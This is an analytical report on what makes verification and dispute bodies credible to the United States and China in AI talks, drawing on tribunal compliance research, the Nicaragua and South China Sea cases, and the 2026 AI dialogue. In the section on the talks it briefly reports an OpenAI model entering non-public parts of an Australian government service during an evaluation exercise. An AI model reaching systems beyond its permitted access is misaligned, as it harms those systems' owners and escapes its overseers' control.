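# What makes a verification or dispute body credible to rival AI powers

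## What verification and dispute bodies do, and where US–China AI talks stand

States that make agreements with their rivals sometimes ask an outside body to help uphold them. A verification body is an organisation or commission that gathers and assesses evidence on whether the parties are keeping an agreement. A dispute body is a court, arbitral tribunal or commission that resolves disagreements about facts or about what the parties owe each other. Governments have used such bodies for nuclear material, chemical weapons, borders and trade. In 2026 the United States and China opened a new round of official talks on artificial intelligence (AI), so the old question of what sort of body two powers that distrust each other would both believe now has practical importance.

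The International Atomic Energy Agency is a verification body. A state that accepts its inspections declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and where. Inspectors visit, count and weigh the material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras so they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has moved the material. If the measurements don't match the declaration, the agency asks the state for an explanation, and its governing board can report a serious case to the UN Security Council.

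The case over the sea border between Peru and Chile is an example of dispute settlement. Peru sued at the International Court of Justice in 2008, and in January 2014 the judges drew a line that gave neither government everything it had asked for. Both accepted it. The two governments disagreed about what some old agreements meant, and neither had hidden anything, so inspections could not have settled the dispute.

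An accusation of cheating usually raises questions of both fact and interpretation. Suppose two states agree to limit the computation used in any single AI training run. Inspectors might establish that a company ran 50,000 chips for two months, stopped, and later started again from the saved model. Somebody would still have to interpret the word "run" to decide whether this was one run over the limit or two below it.

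### Why a rival would want an outsider

Each party to such an agreement fears that the other will cheat in secret, since the honest one would fall behind without knowing why. A state can monitor the other with its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which arms controllers call "national technical means". But if it finds evidence of cheating, showing that evidence may expose how the state got it, and the accused government has little reason to take an adversary's word.

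The honest party also has to fear a false accusation, a risk that is easy to underestimate. In an invented example, a state cheats in one year out of twenty, and its rival's intelligence service raises the alarm in 90 per cent of the years with cheating and 10 per cent of the years without. Over 200 years, the 10 years of cheating produce 9 alarms and the 190 clean years produce 19. So 19 of the 28 alarms are false, even though the service judges nine years out of ten correctly.

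If an outside body with the same accuracy re-examines every alarm, on average it confirms about 8 of the 9 true ones and 2 of the 19 false ones, so a confirmed alarm is right roughly four times in five. It also rejects one true alarm in ten. The improvement depends on the body having its own evidence. If it only rereads the file the accuser handed over, it will tend to repeat the accuser's mistakes and add little.

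Outsiders also bring risks. An inspector inside a data centre can learn things about chips and models unrelated to the agreement, and may pass them to a government or a competitor. A judge may favour one side, or come from a country that cannot risk offending it. A rival may well still prefer an imperfect outsider to no agreement, or to one that each side polices on suspicion alone, but it will want limits on what inspectors see and some say over who judges.

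A body is credible when both rivals believe it enough to use it and to act on findings they dislike. Legal authority is something else. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. The order was legally binding, and Russia fought on. Popularity did not help either: in the same month 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to demand that Russia withdraw. (With so much at stake, Russia might have disobeyed a court it trusted. For someone designing a body the result is the same, which is why the definition includes acting on the finding.)

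Fairness is closer to credibility, but a fair body can still fail to convince a government that cannot see how it works. A body can also be credible without any neutral members. For example, two rival governments may both use a commission made up of equal numbers of their own officials because neither side can outvote the other.

### What there would be to check

An AI agreement could cap large training runs, the weeks or months of computation a developer uses to produce a new model. It could also require each side to declare where its advanced chips are, put every powerful model through agreed safety tests before release, or keep AI out of certain military decisions. Researchers have proposed bodies to check some of these commitments, but none of those bodies exists.

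Computation is harder to monitor than missiles. Missile silos are large, take a long time to build and serve one purpose, and the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's by satellite. A satellite photograph of a data centre can show its size, power lines and cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are computing. The same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

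Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres outside China, and in mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on that as well as on chip sales, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An inspector who found every declared chip in its declared building would still have to find out who had been logging in from abroad. Locating the chips also doesn't locate the finished model, which is a file its owner can copy.

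Inspectors who run safety tests need to know that the model they tested is the one the developer went on to use. This is probably hardest to verify for military uses. From outside, a drone that waits for a human's approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update can remove the approval step. Records of who approved what would help, but the army under inspection keeps them.

### The talks so far

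US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, the first agreement of its kind between the two countries according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The current talks began with Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

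Xi came to Washington for a summit in late September. Just before it, the two sides held a dialogue on AI, which *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described as their first. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked in the preparatory meetings on a way for each government to alert the other to serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). After the summit, both governments announced a standing dialogue and an incident channel.

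The White House and China's State Council announced their AI talks in nearly matching texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

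The White House also wrote that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for it, as Berkowitz noted. The Chinese text does not use the term. Although the difference may only be branding, "superintelligence" in technical writing usually means a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, and a government could use the ambiguity to avoid disclosing an accident with a less capable model. A verification body could not work with two names that might cover different systems.

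The larger gap is that neither text covers who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reviewed the public statements in mid-November and found nothing on these points. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

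The same article describes a case from June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or an American intelligence operation. A prompt message through the channel might help Beijing decide, but it would not prove anything, because it would come from the government under suspicion.

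The September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The plan is separate from the AI channel, and the Chinese statement on it gave few details.

Bessent said on 10 November that Washington expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes pointed out that China's summary of the dialogue listed neither subject. Exchanging best practices also involves much less access than letting the other side watch a test.

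Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced the new chip restrictions. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

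The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") by the Xinhua reporters Yang and Wang (2026), does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination, for precautions against the safety risks of AI, and for keeping AI under human control at all times. The two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan", but for the relationship as a whole. The vocabulary has changed slightly since September, when Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump") used "artificial intelligence" when reporting both men's words. Yang and Wang used the Chinese for "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's words and kept "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

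The source for the third result from Shenzhen, on military decisions, is Bessent's account. He told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on human involvement, but his wording varied in the remarks AsiaOne quoted. He first referred to "any military decisions that SI makes", then said the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

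These are different rules. When a ship's gun shoots down an incoming drone by itself, that is a military decision but hardly a major operation, so the broad rule would forbid it and the narrow one would not. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who switched the system on that morning. The readout by Yang and Wang includes no such agreement, only Xi's general remark about human control. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. China may well accept the principle, but its published account of the meeting does not commit it to doing so.

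Neither government appears to have published any result from the November session of the AI dialogue, or a date on which it took place, by early December. On 24 November an opinion article, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), still described the session as set for that month. Officials may have met quietly, or they may regard the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. The leaders are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expected they would need to settle tariffs and the trade truce.

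None of this creates a verification or dispute body. The dialogue lets officials exchange views, and the channel lets them send messages. Neither government has announced any right to enter the other's data centres, any duty to hand over records, or any panel that could rule that a promise had been broken. The promises are also mostly too vague to verify. Inspectors could not check compliance with "minimum guardrails", for example, because the leaders chose not to define them.

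Trade talks at the same summits have gone a little further. BigGo Finance dated the first meeting of the new US–China trade council to 13 November, and the council's task is to identify about $30 billion of goods on each side for lower tariffs. The council is a negotiating forum and does not judge either side, but outsiders can see whether it completes this task. The AI channel depends on each government choosing to report its own accidents. The two governments have published no list of what to report, so one that stays silent breaks no published rule.

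## How to measure whether rivals trust a body

If the United States and China set up a body to check their promises, their official statements would be a poor guide to whether either of them trusted it, because governments sometimes praise bodies they ignore and complain about ones they obey. Researchers therefore look at what governments do. Most of this research concerns courts and arbitrators, whose written rulings researchers can count.

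*Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005) uses three measures. The first is compliance, the share of a tribunal's judgments that the losing states obey. The second is use, the number of disputes that states bring to the tribunal, preferably adjusted for how many states could bring them. The third is the success of the wider agreement, for example whether trade grows under a trade treaty that has its own court.

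For inspectors, the rough counterparts of these measures are whether governments correct the breaches inspectors report, how often they request or admit inspections, and whether the limit they agreed on holds.

### How selection distorts the figures

Even compliance is hard to measure, because the result can depend on when researchers check. In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled against Albania after British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused to pay, and the two countries settled only in 1992, after Albania's regime changed. A researcher would have recorded defiance in 1990 but something closer to compliance in 1993.

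A worse problem is the selection effect, which arises because states choose which disputes to submit. Imagine a weak court and a strong court, each serving a group of states with 80 minor disputes and 20 serious ones. States won't risk a serious dispute before the weak court, so it hears only the 80 minor ones, and the losers obey 72 of its rulings, or 90 per cent. The strong court's rulings are predictable and governments expect the loser to obey, so they settle the minor disputes without a hearing. The strong court hears only the 20 serious ones, and the losers obey 12 of its rulings, or 60 per cent.

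Among the weak court's states, 28 disputes remain unresolved, compared with 8 for the strong court, even though the weak court has four times as many cases and a much higher compliance rate.

How often governments use a court is an imperfect measure of trust for other reasons too. Some subjects produce more disputes than others, so a mediocre trade court may be busier than an excellent maritime one. An erratic court can also attract more cases, because governments that cannot predict its ruling find it harder to settle beforehand.

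Looking at outcomes under the wider agreement helps account for disputes that never reach a hearing, but other factors also affect those outcomes. Trade, for example, grows when economies grow, regardless of what the judges do. A clean inspection record is just as ambiguous. An inspectorate may find no violations because it is strict enough to deter cheating, or because it is too weak to get into the right building.

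### Why dependent judges might do better

Posner and Yoo's argument starts from the fact that international courts have no police. The UN Charter lets the Security Council enforce ICJ judgments, but *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2026) notes that the Council has never used this power. This raises the question of why a state that loses a case would obey.

Their answer is that it has to go on dealing with the winner. Suppose a treaty makes a river the border between two states. Each would like some land on the far bank but stays on its own side because seizing it would bring retaliation. The treaty holds without a tribunal as long as both value future peace more than the land they could seize. Problems arise when they disagree about what the treaty means or what has happened.

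The United States and Mexico disputed their border at the Chamizal Tract. Under their treaties, the border moved with the Rio Grande when the river shifted gradually by erosion, but stayed put when the river jumped to a new channel. After a flood in 1864 the river lay in a different place, and the records of its earlier course were poor. In such a dispute, each government can withhold documents that help the other side and hire experts who favour its own claim. A neutral tribunal can demand the documents and question both sets of experts, which gives both governments better information than either had alone.

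The loser obeys if what it must give up is worth less to it than continued cooperation and the option of using tribunals again. There is usually a range of outcomes that both governments would prefer to a continuing quarrel, and rulings outside that range are likely to fail. (The Chamizal arbitration itself failed. In 1911 the arbitrators divided the tract, and the United States rejected the award, claiming that they had disobeyed their instructions.)

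Arbitrators stay within the range of rulings both sides can accept because they want more work. An arbitrator could sell the ruling to the higher bidder, but a state that expected to be outbid would refuse to appoint anyone with that reputation. Posner and Yoo call a tribunal "dependent" if the disputing states choose its members for that dispute and can decline to use them again. Its members have a strong reason to find an answer acceptable to both sides.

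Judges on an independent tribunal have fixed terms and can hear a case without the respondent's fresh consent, so they have less to lose by displeasing the parties. They may weigh moral ideals or the interests of states outside the dispute. If their rulings go further than the losing states can accept, those states ignore them and others stop bringing cases. National judges can be independent because police enforce their rulings and a legislature can correct their mistakes, but there is no equivalent between states.

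Posner and Yoo argued from this that independence makes international tribunals less effective. Their weaker claim was that nobody has shown that independence makes them more effective.

### The five-point scale and the results

To test the idea, they gave each tribunal one point for each of these features:

- it can bind a state that has not consented to that case;
- a state has no right to have one of its nationals among the judges;
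- the judges form a permanent body;
- the judges' terms outlast any one dispute;
- other states can intervene in a case.

Arbitration arranged for a single dispute scores 0, and the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) scores 5. The ICJ scores 4 for cases under compulsory jurisdiction, where states have accepted in advance that others may sue them over legal disputes generally. It scores 2 where its authority comes from a particular treaty or from a special agreement to submit one dispute.

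The table gives Posner and Yoo's headline rates of full compliance, with the case counts behind them where they reported them.

| Tribunal | Independence | Full compliance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc arbitration | 0 | 44–94% | 206 obeyed, 14 not, 247 unknown |
| GATT trade panels | 0 | 38% | full concessions in 87 of 226 disputes |
| ICJ, treaty or special agreement | 2 | 72% | 21 obeyed, 8 not, 33 unknown |
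| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | 3 | 4% | one case of full compliance found |
| ICJ, compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 40% | 4 obeyed, 6 not, 20 unknown |
| European Court of Human Rights | 4 | 80% | set aside as a special case |
| European Court of Justice | 4 | 82% | set aside as a special case |
| WTO | 5 | 66% | full concessions in 102 of 154 disputes |

The arbitration range is so wide because of missing data. Posner and Yoo used a survey by A. M. Stuyt of 467 arbitrations between 1794 and 1989, which recorded whether the loser complied in only 220. The loser complied in 206 of those, or 94 per cent. But defiance may be harder to document than compliance. If the losers defied the ruling in all 247 missing cases, the rate is 44 per cent. If half of them complied, it is about 71 per cent. Stuyt also did not explain how he judged compliance.

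Posner and Yoo did not calculate the same range for the ICJ, and calculating it weakens one of their best results. With 20 of the 30 compulsory cases unknown, the true rate could be anywhere from 13 to 80 per cent, while the rate for the other ICJ cases could be between 34 and 87 per cent. Even if the known cases are completely reliable, only ten of them are compulsory, and a gap as wide as the one between 40 and 72 per cent would appear by chance about one time in eight if the type of jurisdiction made no difference.

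The ICJ comparison has another weakness as a test of judges. The same judges hear both kinds of case on the same terms. The most obvious difference is that the respondent in a special agreement case has already chosen to seek a ruling, while the respondent in a compulsory case may be there against its will. Willing litigants might comply more often whoever the judges were.

The trade figures look like a better experiment because one system replaced the other. Under the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a losing government could block a panel's report from being adopted. The WTO reversed the rule in 1995, so a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to drop it. Full concessions then rose from 38 to 66 per cent, the opposite of what the strong thesis predicts.

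Those two percentages include settlements as well as obeyed rulings. For rulings alone, full compliance was 54 per cent in 68 GATT cases from 1980 to 1994 and 73 per cent in 41 WTO cases up to 2000, but the difference was not statistically significant. Posner and Yoo also noted that the WTO introduced new rules on services and intellectual property, and that governments may have started with the easiest complaints under them. In a separate study of disputes between the European Union and the United States, the WTO's advantage over GATT in securing concessions was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for those subjects.

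Between those two trading powers, compliance with rulings fell from 10 of 16 under GATT to 2 of 6 under the WTO. This is the closest the data come to a test of two powerful trade rivals, but compliance in just one more WTO case would have raised that rate from 33 to 50 per cent.

How often states use a body is also hard to interpret. Governments brought about 9 complaints a year under GATT and 35 a year under the WTO, but membership had grown. Posner and Yoo also thought GATT's last years were a fairer comparison than its first decades. When they counted only GATT complaints from 1989 to 1994, and divided by the number of pairs of states that could have had a dispute, they found almost no difference between GATT and the WTO.

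*A Theory of International Adjudication*, the working-paper version, concedes in its abstract that selection effects and other problems make a firm conclusion impossible. The weak thesis is compatible with that concession, but the strong one is hard to support with these numbers.

### The case for constrained independence

Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter, whose earlier work on European courts Posner and Yoo had criticized, replied in the same journal with *Why States Create International Tribunals* (2005). They objected first that they had never treated independence as the key to success, but had listed it as one of thirteen items on a checklist. They then criticized Posner and Yoo's sample.

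Posner and Yoo left out at least fifteen international courts, all of which counted as independent on their own scale. Governments were founding more of these courts and using them more. Helfer and Slaughter cited one count in which over 80 per cent of the cases international tribunals had heard by 2002 came from the previous thirteen years. Governments would be unlikely to do this if independent courts served them badly.

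This is still only evidence about use. Governments can found a court for show, and Helfer and Slaughter admitted that nobody yet knew whether the new courts would be effective. All fifteen were also regional, and they are a poor model for the United States and China because neighbours often have much in common.

The European courts matter more, since they score 4 for independence and governments obey about four-fifths of their rulings. Posner and Yoo set them aside because they see Europe as a political community, whose members are more like Illinois and Indiana than Indonesia and Peru. Helfer and Slaughter found this too convenient. At the time, the European human rights court covered 45 countries, including Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan. It is hard to name a political community that includes all of those countries but excludes the rest of the world.

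Helfer and Slaughter's argument is logically stronger, because a theory that excludes its clearest counterexamples needs a better reason than Posner and Yoo give. But later events slightly favour Posner and Yoo, because the Council of Europe, to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs, expelled Russia in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Helfer and Slaughter also attribute Europe's success largely to private citizens and companies, who can bring cases themselves and then press their governments to obey. An agreement between the United States and China might well give private parties no such role.

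Their most useful objection is that compliance differs from effectiveness. Two states that promise to publish safety policies they already publish will comply perfectly without changing anything. But if they promise to halve their largest AI training runs and do so in two years out of three, their compliance record is worse and the effect is far larger. Compliance can also have little to do with the judges, as at the Iran–US Claims Tribunal, which could pay American claimants from Iranian money already set aside in a bank.

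Helfer and Slaughter then proposed their own theory, "constrained independence". A government that makes a burdensome promise wants others to believe it. They are more likely to believe it if judges the government cannot dismiss will investigate an alleged breach and announce their findings, because exposure brings retaliation and makes future partners wary. A tribunal that gives in to a government during a dispute adds little credibility. So states choose independent judges but limit them by other means.

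Governments can limit a court before it rules by drafting the rules tightly, keeping sensitive subjects out of its reach, screening candidates and controlling the budget. Afterwards they can criticise a ruling, decline to reappoint a judge or leave the treaty. They can also correct the law, as the United States, Canada and Mexico did in 2001 after arbitrators read a clause in their trade agreement more broadly than they liked. The three governments issued a joint statement on the clause's meaning, and a later panel considered itself bound by it. Judges restrain themselves too, since a reputation for stretching the law damages their standing with other judges and lawyers.

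This theory is more realistic than a choice between obedient arbitrators and judges who answer to nobody. It is also harder to refute, because nearly every court faces some government pressure and so fits the theory to some degree. The constraints can also become severe. Helfer and Slaughter described the big trading powers' influence over appointments as a check on the WTO's Appellate Body, and the United States later blocked appointments until the body could no longer hear appeals.

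### Later counts

Other researchers found better compliance with ICJ rulings than Posner and Yoo had. Colter Paulson, whose work Helfer and Slaughter cited, reviewed fourteen cases since 1987 and found full compliance in nine and partial compliance in five. Consent did not seem to help, since three of the five states that had signed a special agreement complied only in part. *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (Llamzon 2008) found no open defiance of a final judgment since 1986, when the United States ignored a ruling that it had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua.

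Part of the difference comes from how compliance is counted. Counting only full compliance gives a rate of 64 per cent for Paulson's fourteen cases, while including partial compliance gives 100 per cent. Both reviews also covered only final judgments, whereas Posner and Yoo's examples of defiance included interim orders, which the ICJ issues while a case is pending. The March 2022 order to Russia was also interim. Llamzon speculated that the Court had become more careful about when it accepted jurisdiction. If so, judges as well as states were selecting the cases, and a court that was cautious about jurisdiction would look more trusted than one that was not.

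The trend may have reversed since then. Garay and colleagues described compliance with the Court's judgments as under growing pressure, while states were bringing the Court disputes connected with the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. A fall in compliance would not necessarily mean that governments trusted the judges less, because these cases are harder than most the Court used to hear.

Comparing compliance across similar disputes is a partial remedy. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (Mitchell and Hensel, 2007) lists every dispute of those kinds that states had submitted to the ICJ or its predecessor. This avoids comparing, say, a fishing boundary with a genocide claim, but it leaves out the border disputes that governments were unwilling to submit.

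Arbitration between foreign investors and states is closer to the dependent model, because the parties usually choose the arbitrators for each case. It has a reputation for strong compliance, but Strain, Lie and colleagues found in *Compliance politics and international investment disputes* that few researchers had checked this systematically, and they built the first public dataset for doing so. Basic records of who had complied were still scarce two decades after Posner and Yoo struggled with Stuyt's missing cases.

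The five-point scale can miss bias, because a judge can have a fixed term and still favour their own country. A study Posner later co-wrote found that ICJ judges tend to favour the countries that appoint them. Evidence from the European and Inter-American human rights courts also suggests that governments are less likely to obey a ruling when some of the judges dissent. Dissent may make a ruling easier to ignore, or the hardest cases may both divide the judges and provoke resistance.

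### When there are only two parties

Helfer and Slaughter conceded that a dependent tribunal may be as effective as an independent one for disputes between two states, and more effective for some of them. They noted that Posner and Yoo's examples overwhelmingly involved such disputes.

If one member of a fifty-state pact cheats, the others find it hard to punish that state without damaging cooperation among themselves. Two states can retaliate against each other without that side effect. The threat of retaliation already makes their promises fairly credible, so a tribunal does not have to. It can serve as an extension of diplomacy, and it makes sense for the two governments to control it closely.

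Chad Bown studied trade disputes between 1973 and 1998 to see whether the defendant's imports from the complaining country grew afterward. He found no sign that the WTO's procedures worked better than those of GATT, its predecessor. Imports grew more when the complainant bought a large share of the defendant's exports and could therefore hurt it by retaliating.

The United States and China can certainly hurt each other. In that situation the two camps nearly agree, and a designer can reasonably propose a panel whose members both governments choose. But retaliation deters only a state that expects to be caught cheating, and Helfer and Slaughter themselves warned that it is rarely a complete deterrent. A hidden training run is much harder to detect than a tariff. Where neither side can observe the other's conduct, a promise to comply is not credible to begin with, and Helfer and Slaughter's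 reason for accepting dependent judges is much weaker.

Posner and Yoo's mechanism also suits some questions better than others. Judges drawing a sea border can choose among many lines, several of which both governments might tolerate. If the question is whether a laboratory exceeded an agreed limit, the correct answer may be yes, and the accused government may reject that answer however it is worded. An arbitrator who hopes for reappointment by both sides then has a reason to call the evidence inconclusive.

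Posner and Yoo could reply that the relevant interest is the one both governments had when they signed. Neither knew then which of them would be accused, so both should have wanted a body that reports cheating. This is a fair answer but an incomplete one, because the arbitrator's next appointment comes after the accusation, when one of the two governments that can veto it is angry.

Their argument also requires a tribunal that hears enough cases for its members to care about the next one. Two governments that quarrel over AI once in five years would not bring enough. Arbitrators with a wider practice might still behave well to protect their professional reputation, but reputation is one of Helfer and Slaughter's constraints.

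Other countries also have an interest in the outcome. Helfer and Slaughter gave the example of two states disputing rights to a migratory fish species, where a tribunal anxious to please both may let them overfish it. A panel that answers only to Washington and Beijing could similarly accept a compromise on AI that also puts everyone else at risk.

The historical record cannot settle these points, because great powers have seldom arbitrated with one another and have done so less over time. In Posner and Yoo's count, which treats the United States as a great power throughout, 33 of the 217 arbitrations that began between 1880 and 1919 were between two great powers, as were 4 of the 34 that began between 1940 and 1979. The most common subjects across the whole period were borders, personal claims and seized ships. Averages from these cases cannot show whether either government would accept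 a finding that it had trained a forbidden model.

A new body could at least keep better records than Stuyt had to work with. It would need to log every complaint, including those the parties settled or dropped, along with what was at stake, what the losing government did and how long that government took to do it. The most informative entries would be findings against a government on something it badly wanted to keep, and there might be only two or three in a decade.

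## What the United States and China have accepted and refused

In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law in its campaign against Nicaragua's government. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal ruled against China over the South China Sea. Both governments boycotted the hearings on the substance and rejected the rulings. But both have let foreign inspectors into chemical plants, and China has let American officials read the audit files of some of its largest companies. Anyone designing a body for the two countries should know what they refused, what they accepted, and why.

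### Nicaragua v. United States

The United States accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946, so any state that had done the same could sue it. It excluded some disputes, including those under a multilateral treaty unless every treaty member affected by the decision joined the case. But it promised six months' notice before ending its acceptance.

By early 1984 the Reagan administration was arming the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government, and the CIA had organised the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. On 6 April Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN that, with immediate effect, the United States no longer accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over disputes with Central American states. Nicaragua sued the United States in that court three days later.

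American lawyers appeared in the first round and argued that Nicaragua itself had never properly accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and that an ongoing armed conflict was a matter for the Security Council. In November 1984 the judges decided by 15 votes to 1 that they could hear the case, and they held the United States to its six months' notice.

In January 1985 the United States withdrew from the case Nicaragua had brought against it at the International Court of Justice. It said the conflict was political and unsuited to a court. It also said that much of its evidence came from intelligence, which it would not reveal in public or to a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. That October it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and it has not accepted it since.

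The case went on without the United States, so Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, did much of the questioning of Nicaragua's witnesses himself. In June 1986 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 3 that the United States had acted unlawfully by training and arming the contras. To avoid the treaty exclusion, the judges applied customary law instead of the UN Charter. Customary law binds states without a treaty and has much the same rules on force. This is legally defensible, but a government that thought it had excluded such a case could fairly feel that the exclusion had given it very little protection.

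The ruling had little practical effect. Two days before it was issued, the House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the contras. The United States later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid compensation. Nicaragua's next government, which wanted American aid, dropped the case in 1991.

The United States remained willing to accept decisions by international judges during the Nicaragua dispute. In October 1984, five ICJ judges drew its sea boundary with Canada in the Gulf of Maine, and both countries accepted it. The two governments had written the question together and had a say in which judges would sit. They had also agreed to go to ordinary arbitration if the Court did not form the panel in time.

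The United States also continued to defend cases brought under particular treaties, including several brought by Iran. But it has cut back on that kind of consent as well. In 2005, after losing cases about foreigners on death row, it left an agreement that allowed suits over consular rights. In 2018, it left a similar agreement on diplomatic relations, days after the Palestinians used it to challenge the move of the American embassy to Jerusalem.

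### The South China Sea arbitration

The People's Republic of China has never accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction or been a party to a contested case there. But when it ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, it agreed that other members could take it to arbitration over some maritime disputes without seeking its consent again. In 2006 it used an option in the treaty to exclude several subjects, including sea boundaries, historic title and military activities.

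The Philippines brought a case in January 2013 and avoided those exclusions by leaving out the questions of who owned any island and where a boundary should run. It asked whether the treaty allowed China's claim to historic rights inside the "nine-dash line", which takes in most of the South China Sea, and what legal status certain reefs had. Under the treaty, a full island can generate an economic zone of 200 nautical miles, while a rock gets only 12 nautical miles of territorial sea.

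China sent the papers back and refused to take part. Under the treaty, each side names one of the five arbitrators and the two sides agree on the other three, but if a party does nothing, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea fills the empty places. The Philippines had picked Rüdiger Wolfrum, a German. The tribunal's president at the time, Shunji Yanai of Japan, named Stanislaw Pawlak, a Pole, to China's place and then chose the other three: a Frenchman, a Dutchman and, as presiding arbitrator, Chris Pinto of Sri Lanka. Pinto soon stepped down because his wife was a Philippine citizen, and Thomas Mensah of Ghana replaced him.

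An absent party does not lose automatically, so the tribunal still had to satisfy itself that it had jurisdiction and that the claims were well founded. China never filed a defence, but in December 2014 it published a position paper, which the tribunal treated as a formal objection and considered in a separate hearing.

China's main objection was that the case was really about sovereignty over the islands, which the treaty doesn't cover. The tribunal agreed that a sovereignty dispute existed, but said it could decide whether a reef was a rock without deciding which country owned it. China also argued that both countries had committed to negotiate, notably in a 2002 declaration between China and the Southeast Asian states. The tribunal held that the declaration was a political document and did not rule out arbitration.

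The objection about sea boundaries was harder to answer. If any of the Spratly Islands qualified as a full island, its maritime zone might overlap with the Philippines' own, and the tribunal had no power to draw a boundary between them. Part of the tribunal's jurisdiction therefore depended on its finding that none of the Spratlys qualified, not even Itu Aba, which has fresh water and a Taiwanese garrison. The arbitrators reasoned that a garrison supplied from outside does not show that a place can support a community of its own. Critics of the award, not all of them Chinese, consider this reading of the treaty too strict.

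In July 2016 the tribunal unanimously decided most of the case for the Philippines, but it declined to rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal because the standoff involved military activities. China called the award null and void.

Vice Foreign Minister Liu Zhenmin attacked the arbitrators as well as the ruling. He pointed out that Yanai came from Japan, which had its own island dispute with China, and that Yanai had advised Japan's prime minister on loosening the limits on its armed forces. Liu added that four of the five arbitrators came from the European Union, that the fifth had lived in Europe for years, and that the Philippines had paid them.

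There are good replies to China's objections. China could have named one arbitrator and helped choose three more. Yanai's fellow judges, one of them Chinese, had elected him president, and he had at first appointed an Asian arbitrator to preside. The Philippines paid China's share of the costs because China wouldn't. These replies seem legally sufficient to me, and would to most lawyers, but they did nothing for the award's standing in Beijing. An appointing authority, the outsider who names members when the parties cannot agree, is most useful when one side boycotts, but that is also when the appointer's nationality is easiest to attack.

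Better appointments probably would not have prevented either refusal. The United States had a judge of its own nationality on the bench and left anyway, while China turned down the chance to appoint one. Both governments thought they were being asked to give up something central to their security or territory, in a case they had not agreed to at the time.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit files

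Chinese companies that sell shares in New York must have their accounts audited, and American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that Congress set up in 2002, and it inspects accounting firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. For years China did not let it inspect firms there. Winston & Strawn, a law firm, attributed this to Chinese laws that bar foreign securities regulators from inspecting in China and bar anyone from giving them documents without official approval.

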